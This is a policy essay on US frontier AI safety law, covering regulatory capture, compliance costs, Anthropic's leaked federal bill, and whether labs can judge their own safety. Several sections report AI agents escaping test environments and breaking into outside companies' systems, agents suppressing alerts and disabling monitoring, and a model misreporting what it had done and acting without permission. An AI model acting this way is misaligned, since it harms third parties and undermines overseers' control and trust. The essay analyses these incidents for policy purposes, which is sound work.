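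The theory describes how capture could happen, but R Street doesn't identify an AI safety law that has had this effect. The theory is also hard to test against companies' behavior, because it treats sincere and cynical support alike. There is some evidence that industry practice shapes the law. CSIS found that the strictest state bills had failed by June 2026, while more modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had passed. Such a law requires little change from the leading companies, while a newcomer has to build the same procedures from scratch. But legislators might have copied those procedures only to show that their rules were practical.

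R Street would rely instead on private standards bodies, insurers and other competing providers of rules. It expects providers that give false assurances to lose credibility and customers. This works best when customers bear the harm themselves, because a small risk to strangers gives them little reason to leave.

### What happened in other regulated markets

The best-known evidence on regulation and concentration comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which authorities began to enforce in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, followed more than 27,000 popular websites through that year and recorded which outside vendors each used for services such as advertising and visitor measurement. A week after enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15 percent. Concentration in the vendor market had risen by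 17 percent, because websites tended to keep the biggest vendors. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook drove the increase.

Overall, both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, although advertising vendors were still 6.3 percent more concentrated than before. The reversal is hard to interpret. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have concluded that they could ignore the law. Websites' use of vendors had also been growing for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group to show what would have happened without GDPR. They put more weight on the changes in the first week, which slow trends can't explain.

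Website owners who shared visitors' data with a careless vendor risked being fined themselves, so they had a reason to choose a large, familiar one. The American frontier AI laws place duties on the developer, not on a bank that buys access to its model. A cautious bank might still prefer a famous supplier, but these laws don't make hiring a small one riskier.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, reported larger effects. They analyzed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave. New app launches fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the long-run market, they estimated that consumers lost about a third of the value they got from apps. However, Google was also removing low-quality apps in those years, and the store data don't show which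 apps left because of the law.

Even if the estimates are right, they concern a rule that applied to very small developers. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* explains that someone who made a free game alone had to ask users for permission before using their data to target advertising, and had to let them see, correct and erase that data. SB 53 does not cover developers who train models with fewer than 10^26 operations. The study is a good argument for exempting small firms, which the frontier laws already do.

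Stephen Ryan's 2012 study in *Econometrica* examined how regulation affected the cost of entering the American cement industry. Ryan modeled companies' decisions to open plants, close them or change their capacity, and estimated their costs before and after Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990. The amendments significantly raised the cost of opening a plant, which existing producers didn't have to pay again. He estimated that buyers and producers together lost between $810 million and $3.2 billion as a result. A conventional analysis, which adds up compliance costs and assumes that the same companies stay in the market, would have missed the harm to buyers and shown existing producers losing from the amendments when they had gained.

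This study is the strongest support for the entrenchment argument, because the regulated companies benefited. It applies best to a licensing system, in which new developers would need approval before selling anything. SB 53 requires no license, and its duties recur every year for old and new developers alike. Its heaviest duties begin only after a company has earned $500 million in a year, when it is already in the market. Investors may still consider those costs when deciding whether to back a start-up, but the costs are distant and arise only if the company succeeds.

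In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang measured how the burden of regulation in general varies with company size. They estimated the share of wages spent on compliance tasks from data on the jobs in each workplace. The share was highest at firms with around 500 employees, about 47 percent above that of the smallest firms, and fell among larger ones. An earlier draft by Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) put the average for 2002 to 2014 at 1.34 to 3.33 percent of wages. The measure leaves out payments to outside lawyers and accountants, but a summary of the research for the Cato Institute cites industry surveys in which outside advisers account for 2.8 percent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing.

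That pattern would make sense if the smallest firms were exempt from many rules and the largest spread their fixed costs over more business. Frontier AI laws have the same structure. The cost of complying with other rules isn't a reliable estimate of the cost of AI safety work, but the shape of the curve suggests that a funding requirement would hurt Osier AI more than either a ten-person start-up or Tarn Labs.

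### Estimates of what start-ups would pay

Opponents of state AI laws often cite large compliance costs for small companies. An opinion article in Fortune gives three examples, none of which involves a frontier safety law. The first is PerceptIn, a self-driving start-up that budgeted $10,000 for compliance and paid more than $344,000 per deployment before it went out of business. The others are hiring tools, which face different rules in California, Colorado and New York City, and California's privacy and cybersecurity requirements, which cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year, according to the article.

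The article also cites an analysis by Harvard Kennedy School researchers in which a 200 percent increase in fixed compliance costs turns a start-up's 13 percent profit margin into a 7 percent loss. If revenue and other costs stay the same, this implies that compliance rises from 10 to 30 percent of revenue. The example illustrates how fixed costs can ruin a small company, but SB 53 would add nothing to the costs of a start-up that builds an employment-screening tool on someone else's model.

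The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, has a much larger estimate. In November 2025, it calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group's chief economist expects from faster AI adoption. The total depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. The analysis concerns state AI legislation in general, with 1,134 bills introduced in 2025, so it can't show what a safety duty on a handful of large developers would cost.

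These figures may be good reasons to simplify rules for hiring software or self-driving cars. But an estimate relevant to frontier laws would have to cover companies just above and just below the thresholds, and these figures don't.

### What the companies have asked for

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability. He added that he didn't want to slow down smaller start-ups or open-source projects. Critics of entrenchment cite this proposal most often, and given the cement study, their concern was reasonable. But *Time* reported a month later that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to keep its general-purpose systems out of the AI Act's "high-risk" category. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous.

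OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed a strict bill that would have exempted their small competitors. California's SB 1047 of 2024 would have required safety plans and annual outside audits for models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Anthropic asked for amendments and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Prominent start-up investors fought the bill too, partly out of concern for companies that build on open models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

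By 2026, OpenAI was supporting a state law, Illinois's SB 315, which it called "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", according to Mondaq. The act requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits. On the day the Illinois House passed it unanimously, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit the laws of California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI may have given up little by endorsing the bill, since it had overwhelming support and the company was already preparing to comply.

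OpenAI has also sought a single federal system. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed the company's proposal and found that it described the preemption of state law in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds or institutions that would be used to assess models. Policymakers would have to develop most of those later. If Congress enacted preemption first, companies would escape state law before the federal system could replace it.

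### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) argued that Congress should override state laws only if it enacted a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. The framework also listed ways to stop dangerous models. An agency could bar a developer from releasing more of its most powerful models until the developer corrected a violation, or the agency could be required to seek a court order to do so.

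In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and met SB 53's thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage. The risk would also have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could have suspended a model.

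The draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, subjects that make up much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would have left child-safety and civil-rights laws in place.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill from July. The main complaints in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) are that evaluators could certify themselves and that the government would find it very hard to stop a model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not also tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

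By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. The act's original version would have overridden many of the same state laws. But Hashim notes that Anthropic's draft went further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to block than under existing law.

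Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less severe, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic with proposing more than other developers had. He preferred some of its terms to the FRONTIER Act's, including continuous employment of auditors and better access to information. But he predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

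Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued in remarks collected by the newsletter thezvi that the draft was weaker than Anthropic's June framework and in places weaker than existing state laws. By the company's June standard, he argued, it should not have overridden those laws at all. His argument is hard to answer for the version that leaked. The framework had allowed for court enforcement, so Anthropic hadn't invented that restriction for the bill, but the framework had also recommended standards for evaluators and suggested exploring a licensing system.

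Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted to become law. He called its preemption language "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In a statement that thezvi reprinted, he wrote that the new text would make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model. He defended a meaningful standard of proof for blocking models as protection against abuse, but agreed that it should not be so high that the government never uses the power.

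Cimino also pointed to provisions that Anthropic had added after AI agents escaped their developers' control that summer. A court could halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model as well as its public release, and companies would have to report any model that escaped containment and gained access to outside systems. Cimino wrote that the draft took its damage thresholds from California law, and that it was probably time to reconsider them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter, welcomed the power over internal use but thought the reply dealt with details and did not address the central bargain. He wanted the government to be able to suspend a dangerous model before defending the decision in court.

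Broadband Breakfast reported that on November 19, Representative Lori Trahan released an outline of a new version of the FRONTIER Act, which she had introduced with Jay Obernolte. The new version would leave stronger state laws in force. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a *Politico* report that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Anthropic's preferred form of preemption is therefore less likely to become law than it was when the company drafted its bill.

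### What lobbying can reveal about motive

Anthropic's draft would have been a poor way to hurt start-ups, because the company based it on a June framework that would cover only the largest developers. The limits on blocking models would have helped OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic. The draft is better evidence of attempted regulatory capture than of entrenchment, since it would have given the regulated companies a weak regulator and freed them from some state laws, whether or not any competitor suffered.

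Anthropic also had a recent reason to fear government discretion. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock acknowledged that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit powers that a hostile president could abuse. Mowshowitz was less charitable and thought Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government unable to enforce rules against anyone, though the bill's text fits both explanations.

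In September, President Trump rejected AI executives' calls to slow development and asked when the leaders of any industry had sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The question has some force, because companies seldom ask for rules they can't survive. But a company can support a rule it can afford because the rule is good, because it expects something worse otherwise, or because a rival can't afford it. We can't tell which reason applies just from knowing that the company would survive the rule.

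The wider record suggests that the large developers have mostly tried to limit their own obligations. If they had mainly wanted to burden smaller rivals, OpenAI would have had little reason to abandon licensing, and the companies would probably have sought lower thresholds. Instead, they accepted state laws that exempt small developers and then asked Congress for one national standard. They may have lobbied differently in private, and their public statements can't rule out that they saw a competitive advantage as a welcome side effect. A rule can drive out competitors even if its supporters are sincere, so legislators need to examine who would pay and who would be exempt.

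### The cost of training as a barrier

Defenders of safety duties reply that start-ups rarely reach the frontier anyway. An article that cites Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute notes that training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips and large private datasets, both increasingly controlled by a handful of companies. If a new developer needs $1 billion for its first competitive model, $20 million in fixed safety duties adds 2 percent to its costs. Few investors willing to risk $1 billion would withdraw over that increase.

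The reply is weaker if training becomes cheaper. R Street considers the market open to new competitors and cites R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The same duties would add 20 percent to the spending of a developer that could compete for $100 million. The revenue threshold would exempt that developer from most of the duties at first, but a spending floor that applied in full at $500 million in revenue could take effect just as the developer began to challenge the leaders.

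High training costs also make each remaining challenger more valuable. If only five or six companies trade the lead, a rule that keeps out another does more damage than it would in a market with hundreds of suppliers. Protecting the leaders from challengers would not be enough to make them spend on safety, though supporters who blame competition for low safety spending might see some benefit in a smaller field. In the competition game, both companies would still skip the safety work if their market shares were fixed.

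## The case that companies would be judging their own safety

A safety duty that spares every small competitor could still leave the public unprotected if the companies it covers decide whether they have met it. Gallagher makes this objection in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks companies' safety policies. Gallagher argues that companies write the rules and judge themselves against them, while competition pushes them to relax both the rules and the judgments.

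Suppose Tarn Labs wants to know whether a new model is too dishonest to release. The company decides that the model may lie in at most half of its answers on a test. Its staff write the questions, run the test and decide which doubtful answers count as lies. Its executives decide whether to release the model, and SB 53 allows them to rewrite the plan if they dislike the result. Everyone making these decisions works for a company that loses money if the model is late.

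A company can wrongly pass its own model without anyone being dishonest. Suppose a model passes if it lies on fewer than 50 percent of 1,000 test questions, and its true rate is 51 percent. It would pass by luck about one time in four. Staff who expected a pass may blame a failing score on badly worded questions, write new ones and try again. With up to four attempts, the model would have about a 70 percent chance of passing at least once. An outside tester who had to publish the first score would fail the same model about three times in four.

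Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety policy, as saying that the policy's original version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had found a dangerous capability, it might have had to slow down while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky also said he did not believe the company had made unreasonable calls because of this pressure. His account is good evidence that the pressure exists, but not that it changed a result.

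Critics often treat three separate failures as one. A company's plan may set too weak a standard, its staff may run or interpret a test in a biased way, or the company may break a sound plan without consequence. An honest auditor could catch a biased test but would have to pass a company that followed a weak plan. Strict standards achieve little if nobody can find or punish a breach.

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) mainly criticizes the standards, pointing out that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. That is a fair description of American law. EU law comes closer to requiring this, although each company still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate large developers as companies, has defended the American approach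 by arguing that AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but doesn't think this means the companies should.

### Why a vague promise is safer than a precise one

Because SB 53 penalizes a company for departing from its own plan, it can reward the company for promising very little. Compare what Tarn Labs and Osier AI might write about biological weapons:

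| Company | Published commitment |
|---|---|
| Tarn Labs | Before each release, 80 people without biology training will attempt a planning exercise, half of them with the model's help. If the model raises the success rate by more than 20 percentage points, we will not release it until two named safeguards are working. |
| Osier AI | We evaluate our models for serious biological risks and apply safeguards proportionate to what we find. |

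Both companies run the same exercise. Six of the 40 people working alone succeed, compared with 16 of the 40 using the model, a rise of 25 percentage points. Each company has only one safeguard ready and releases the model anyway. The Attorney General can use two documents, the test record and the release announcement, to prove that Tarn Labs broke the law. To win against Osier AI, the state would have to show that one safeguard was not proportionate to the risk, and Osier AI could hire experts to testify that it was enough.

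The two models are equally dangerous, but only Tarn Labs, which told the public something useful, is in legal trouble. The maximum fine of $1 million would not make it wait for the second safeguard if that took six more weeks and the model earned $10 million a week. Its lawyers could still reasonably suggest copying Osier AI's wording next year to avoid another lawsuit.

SB 53's ban on materially false statements limits this tactic somewhat, since it also covers a company's claims about its own compliance, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Osier AI could not claim to have run an exercise it had skipped, but the word "proportionate" would be hard to prove false. New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail" should make such wording harder to defend once the RAISE Act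 takes effect.

Anthropic has done something close to what Tarn Labs' lawyers would suggest. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out detailed commitments, but just before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed policy therefore has no legal force. The framework does, but it contains so little to enforce that an auditor would probably find Anthropic had followed it.

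Nathan Calvin of Encode has criticized the same document for containing no binding provisions on internal use. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin's wider criticisms by listing decisions that had required sacrifices from the company, including supporting SB 53, delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological information aggressively. These decisions count in Anthropic's favor, but they were voluntary, and Calvin was objecting to the lack of binding requirements.

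### The White House commitments of 2023

Vague safety promises were a problem even before any state could enforce them. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more joined over the following year. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reviewed their progress after the first year. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said that most companies technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, they had promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, but the wording was so loose that a reward scheme arguably complied even though it excluded many problems with the models themselves.

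Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments specifically mentioned. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, a possible precursor, but nobody had the job of deciding whether that was a good enough substitute.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, later scored all 16 companies. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats, and gave a point for each item that the company's own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent.

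The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of them scored zero. Several of the 11 mostly don't develop models, though, and had few weights to protect. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, must have averaged a little over 50 percent. A company might also have good reason to keep its security practices secret.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company can score low because it did the work but published nothing about it. A high score can overstate what a company did, because the evidence came from the company itself. The study is therefore less useful for showing which companies kept their commitments than for showing that the public still couldn't tell well over a year later. Wang and colleagues recommended more precise commitments and disclosures that outsiders can verify. SB 53 has since required disclosure,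 but it lets each company decide how precise to be.

### Departures from the companies' own frameworks

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI wrote a legal framework detailed enough to check. The framework, published in May 2026, commits the company to assess each new model for four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI must assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and has committed to particular safeguards for each tier.

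In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

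OpenAI's answer addresses part of the gap. Under the older policy, it published a rating for Astra's cyber risk, which was the highest possible. But the Midas Project says the older policy has no assessment for loss of control, the risk that most worried people after that summer's incidents. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, in which case the dispute would depend on whether its framework promised to publish them. OpenAI, which Gallagher reports was valued at $730 billion, could be fined up to $3 million if a court found three violations.

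The accusation also supports one reply to critics of self-assessment. A small nonprofit with no special access noticed the missing tiers by comparing two sets of public documents, as supporters of mandatory publication had hoped. It couldn't have made this accusation against a company that had promised no tiers.

Gallagher lists three earlier cases, and each company had an answer to the accusation:

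| Company | What the Midas Project says happened | The company's answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | It rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cyber risk but did not apply the safeguards against misaligned behavior that this rating required | The wording was "ambiguous", and the safeguards were meant only for models that can also work autonomously for long periods |
| Google, February 2026 | It released a much more capable version of its Deep Think mode without publishing a new risk evaluation | Deep Think ran on an older model, whose evaluation applied, and further tests had confirmed that it was safe |
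| xAI, August 2025 | A week after setting a limit of 50 percent on a test of lying, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent | The limit did not apply to a model designed for coding |

OpenAI's answer is the weakest on its merits. It read its rule as applying only when a model had a certain ability, but admitted it had no robust way to measure that ability, so the rule could hardly ever take effect. Two outside commentators, Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the text unambiguous. OpenAI could still act on its own reading, because no independent body could settle the question before the release.

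The case against Google is more circumstantial. Deep Think scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, up from 31.1 percent for the older model, and a week later Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If Google tested the new model properly, as it says it did, the safety work was done but the public went without the results for a week.

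xAI's limit was generous even where the company applied it, since a model could lie in nearly half its answers and pass. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent. A score one point inside the limit doesn't prove that xAI adjusted the test or the model to get there. But an outsider who sees only the final number can't rule it out either, and this is the position the public is in with most results that companies report about themselves.

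All of these accusations come from one advocacy organization that looks for violations, and its list leaves out companies that kept to their frameworks. In at least one prominent case, a company held back a model over safety concerns. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reproduces parts of a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and had pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

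OpenAI's own staff designed those tests, ran them and reported a result that led the company to give up a product, which suggests that self-assessment can work. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the decision as routine and said the model would not have been good for users. A model that misleads its customers is a bad product, so the company's interests matched the public's. Self-assessment is harder when customers would love a model that would also help someone build a weapon.

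### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a promise to pause development if the company could not put the required safeguards in place. Gallagher calls it the strongest safety commitment any frontier developer had made. In February 2026, Anthropic published a third version of the policy without that promise.

The company was open about its reasons. Karnofsky pointed to the pressure to find models harmless. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead". In July 2024, policy writers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate a commitment that hurt returns.

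Anthropic changed the standard openly and before breaching it, so it did not break its policy, and no law prevented the change. An auditor checking compliance would have found nothing wrong the day before the change or the day after. Even if the pledge had been in the company's legal framework, SB 53 would have required Anthropic to publish a justification but would not have prevented the change. The episode therefore supports the case for having someone else set a minimum standard much more than it supports the claim that Anthropic's tests are biased.

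It also fits the competition argument for regulation fairly well. Anthropic had promised to accept a burden that its rivals could avoid, and eventually dropped the promise. Gallagher concludes that the pledge failed because it bound only one company. A rule that made every frontier developer pause under the same conditions would remove that problem, but the developers couldn't then define those conditions themselves.

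### Who discovered the incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, it concluded on July 20, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, that the agents were probably its own. OpenAI announced this on July 21.

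Freedman and Hadfield (2026) recount in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that Anthropic reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Nobody at Anthropic had noticed at the time. The company then disclosed its findings.

Freedman and Hadfield, who both campaign for independent verification, argue that the public knows about these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is true of Anthropic's three incidents but too strong for the attack on Hugging Face, whose own security team had spotted suspicious activity. Still, without OpenAI's statement, the public might never have learned who was behind that attack. It is hard to dispute their more general point that no independent institution would have found the incidents if the companies had kept quiet.

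Victims also depend on developers to warn them promptly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports California's allegation that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The access involved Australia's Medicare system, and OpenAI reportedly told the Australian government weeks after learning of it. In September, a wider OpenAI review found that agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with US Census Bureau and Securities and Exchange Commission websites. OpenAI disclosed this itself and told CBS News, for *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, that it had notified the affected organizations.

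A developer that discloses an incident also gets to explain it first. Anthropic wrote to Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test environment and not as evidence of misaligned goals. According to Calvin's account in Mowshowitz's newsletter, the company later retreated from the letter. The explanation matters because legislators might respond to a misconfiguration with better procedures, but to a misaligned model with limits on its use.

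California's SB 53 may not have required companies to report any of this, since it counts loss of control over a model only when somebody is hurt. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to fill part of this gap by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organization's security.

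Even for a reportable incident, the 15-day clock starts only when the developer discovers it, and the act does not define "discover", as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out. Suppose Tarn Labs loses control of a model in April, somebody is hurt, and the company first reads the relevant logs in July. It could argue that it has until August to report. A competitor that read its logs every day would have had to report in April, so the wording favors companies that monitor their models less closely.

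### SB 53's first year

Supporters of California's SB 53 expected companies' safety claims to be checked. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and publish the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The evidence is supposed to help legislators write better rules later. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step, and they want California to go further by strengthening the organizations that evaluate models, ensuring that government receives enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI systems that automate AI research.

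They also treat some basic matters as undecided, including how detailed the companies' frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. Since then, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California office that receives the incident reports. These moves don't discredit their work, but they illustrate how few people have the expertise that both companies and regulators need.

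Other readers of the law doubt that it does much to verify compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, tips from staff and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the act provides no systematic way to check compliance. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concluded that the act only makes companies disclose their intentions, although the risks call for proof of what they have done. These critics have the stronger argument about the text, since the act gives no agency the power to inspect a developer.

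Employees can fill some of the gap. In 2024, an OpenAI whistleblower told the *Washington Post* that the company had rushed through its testing of GPT-4o in a week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. SB 53, which did not exist then, now protects certain staff who report such dangers. But whistleblowers can reveal only what somebody at the company knows, so they would not have helped with Anthropic's undetected incidents.

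ARI's prediction has proved fairly accurate. The Midas Project's accusation became public through *Fortune*, and Attorney General Rob Bonta began a formal investigation of OpenAI only after the attack on Hugging Face had become international news. His office subpoenaed the company around the start of October. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reported that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the whole industry and that attorneys general from 15 states had asked OpenAI for information about the attack.

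Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it misled the public about the safety of its testing and knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The *Los Angeles Times*, in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), quotes his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major developer had identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

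The suit rests on two much older bodies of law, California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. The first covers unlawful and fraudulent business practices, and the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more. No fine under SB 53 appears to be public. Critics overstate their case when they say companies face no consequences, but the consequences so far have come from outside the framework system and after the harm.

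Much of the state's evidence came from OpenAI. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and it had publicly reported that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. These disclosures are the best available answer to the charge that developers hide their failures, but the state's use of them may make other developers more cautious about disclosure. If Tarn Labs logs 80 incidents and reports them, it gives the state a list of possible violations, while a rival that monitors its agents less closely has fewer incidents to report.

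The monitoring duty OpenAI requested would help with that problem because it would apply to every developer. On November 18, two days after the suit, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that go further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state, not the companies, would set the baseline standards, with independent testing to check them.

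## Does required spending turn into safety?

A legislator setting a spending floor today would have to guess how much developers already spend on safety, because no frontier developer appears to have published an audited figure. The guess matters because supporters and critics disagree first about what a floor would buy. If companies met it mostly by relabelling existing work as safety, the floor would burden challengers like Osier AI and reassure the public with a figure that reflected little new safety work.

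### What developers spend now

The best public figure on how much computing power goes to safety covers one company for one week. In September 2026, Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would report how it divides its computing power. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20 went to safety work. For research driven by AI systems, the share was about 12 percent. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) as examples of what Anthropic counted as safety work.

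The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* reports that Anthropic called these figures conservative because, when computing power advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work. Even so, figures from a single week can mislead if a large training run starts or ends around then. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, but it calculated these itself. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, also interpreted the category differently, describing the computing power as going to "safety monitoring", which is much narrower than alignment research.

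Stock-market filings can omit safety spending, although they might seem a better source because companies face penalties for misleading investors. Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose how much the company had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic did warn in the prospectus that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

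The public version of the prospectus, filed in October, allows a rough upper limit on Anthropic's computing bill for safety research in the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in those six months, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports. Six percent of that is about $540 million. If the July week was typical, the bill for safety research must have been lower, because much of the $8.95 billion paid for serving customers. Salaries would be an additional cost.

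Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to the same filing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Such a delay can cost a company far more than a research team, but it never appears in the accounts as safety spending, so it would not count toward a spending floor.

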